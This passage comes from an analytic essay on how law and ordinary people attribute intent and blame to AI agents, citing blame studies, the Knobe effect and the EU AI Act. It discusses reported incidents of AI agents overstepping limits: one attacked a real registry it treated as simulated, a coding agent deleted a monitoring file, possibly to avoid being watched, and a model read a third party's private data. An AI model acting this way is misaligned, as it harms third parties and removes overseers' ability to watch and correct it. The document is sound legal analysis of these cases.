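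Under this proposal, we need to describe an agent's act *before* it happens, because the agent must recognise the act as one the law forbids. Many legal duties contain a mental element. To avoid fraud, for instance, an agent must be able to tell a false statement made to mislead from an honest error. Those who deny that agents have intentions would have to rewrite these duties in terms of the contents of the agent's records and the likely effects of its acts.

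In the Claude incidents, Mythos 5 recognised that it shouldn't attack the real registry, but it went ahead because it treated the registry as simulated. A stronger commitment to computer misuse law would have made little difference if the model had still interpreted the facts to suit its task. An agent meant to follow the law therefore needs a duty to check the facts as well as a duty not to do wrong knowingly, and negligence may be a more useful standard for it than intention.

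### How people blame machines

Jurors, customers and voters will judge these incidents whatever lawyers decide about mental elements. Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested how people make such judgments in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). They gave 513 people a story in which a human, a company or a robot knowingly ran a risk of serious harm, and the harm either occurred or didn't. The participants judged how wrong the act was, how much blame the actor deserved, and whether the actor had known of the risk and wanted the harm.

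Participants judged the robot fairly similarly to the person and the company, and they attributed similar states of mind to all three. To test whether participants meant literally that the robot knew something, Stuart and Kneer let them say instead that it merely "knew", in quotation marks. Most were unwilling to do so.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart told 347 people about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. The more sophisticated it seemed, the more willing people were to say that it had recklessly ignored a known risk, and the more they blamed it. The results also suggested that blame moved from the human user to the system. If jurors do the same, a company can benefit from saying that its agent was clever and made its own decisions. That description could still sway jurors under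 a rule like California's, which stops the company from using it as a defence.

People sometimes blame an agent without attributing much of a mind to it. In two studies with a total of 3,559 participants, Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents despite attributing few mental states to them (*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, 2021). Participants also doubted that the punishment would deter anyone or satisfy the demand for retribution, and they were unwilling to let the agents own assets, which an agent would need to pay a fine. Perhaps some were expressing anger about the harm and had no settled view of who was guilty.

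Researchers also disagree about the effect of a bad outcome. Stuart and Kneer found, to their surprise, that people blamed the robot less when harm followed than when it didn't, and suggested that people might be wary of letting the responsible humans escape blame. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to people and machines across more than 80 scenarios and concluded that we tend to judge people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. All these studies used short stories about imaginary events, and a jury that has heard weeks of evidence about one system may reason differently.

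Jurors who use the word "intentionally" may also not be describing the agent's aims. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe told 78 people in a New York park about a company chairman who starts a new programme to make money and says he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 77 per cent said he had *not* helped intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both stories. Philosophers call this asymmetry the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

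If people judge machines in the same way, the harm of losing the monitoring may lead them to say that the coding agent ended it intentionally, even if they accept that the agent wanted only speed. Ashton and Franklin mention their own experiments, unpublished at the time, in which people ascribed intent to algorithms in nearly the same way as to humans. To determine purpose in the Model Penal Code's sense, a court would do better to ask jurors what the agent was aiming at and what it expected, without using the word "intentionally".

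### What objective standards leave out

Ashton and Franklin object that the law can't always ignore intention, because some acts are wrong only when done with a certain intent. Competition law, for example, often forbids conduct that aims to drive rivals out of business. A shop may make the same price cut to clear old stock or to ruin the shop next door. Deception also depends on what the speaker intends the hearer to believe. Ashton and Franklin argue that such laws become unenforceable if courts refuse to look for intent in an algorithm.

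Legislators can sometimes avoid the problem by rewording the law. The European Union's AI Act forbids certain manipulative techniques that have the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A prosecutor who can't prove the objective can rely on the effect. This approach doesn't work everywhere. For example, a ban on every price that ruins a rival would punish shops whose prices are low because they are efficient.

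Objective standards can also leave out information that engineers need to prevent a repeat. A court that finds the coding agent's owner careless can order the same payment whether the agent mistook the monitoring file for rubbish or deleted it to avoid being watched. The two cases need different fixes, because a clearer file name might prevent the mistake but would help an agent trying to avoid monitoring find the file.

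Those who favour objective standards can reply that compensation doesn't depend on a model's internal states. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 read one person's private information on a third party's machine. That person has the same complaint whether the model was careless, mistaken or indifferent, and shouldn't have to wait for researchers to settle which it was. Making the victim prove what the model was thinking would be especially unfair, since the company holds the records and the model.

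Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* goes further, arguing that politicians needn't decide whether an AI system has gone rogue if they make the right people liable, because those people will then have to solve the problem themselves. This argument has considerable merit, since a company that has to pay for every break-in has a good reason to find out why its agents break in.

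A company also has a reason not to look for incidents, or not to disclose them. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by reviewing old runs, and the Australian government learned of it only because OpenAI sent an email. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in October, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to send such notifications, and said they would welcome a law requiring them. The Australian review recommended compulsory reporting within a fixed time, and HeadTopics reports that companies which report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. If companies were liable but had no duty to report, those that kept poor records would benefit.

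Deciding on punishment requires more information than deciding on compensation. We think worse of a company that knew its agent would attack strangers than of one that failed to foresee it, and a fair penalty should reflect the difference. The relevant state of mind is that of the company's staff, but what they knew, or should have known, depends partly on what their agents had been doing. Suppose an investigation establishes that the coding agent removes any monitoring it can find, including monitoring that doesn't slow its work. Before the company reads the findings, its failure to protect the file may be an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness. If it reads them and gives the agent the same permissions on the next project, it is being reckless, because it is consciously disregarding a risk.
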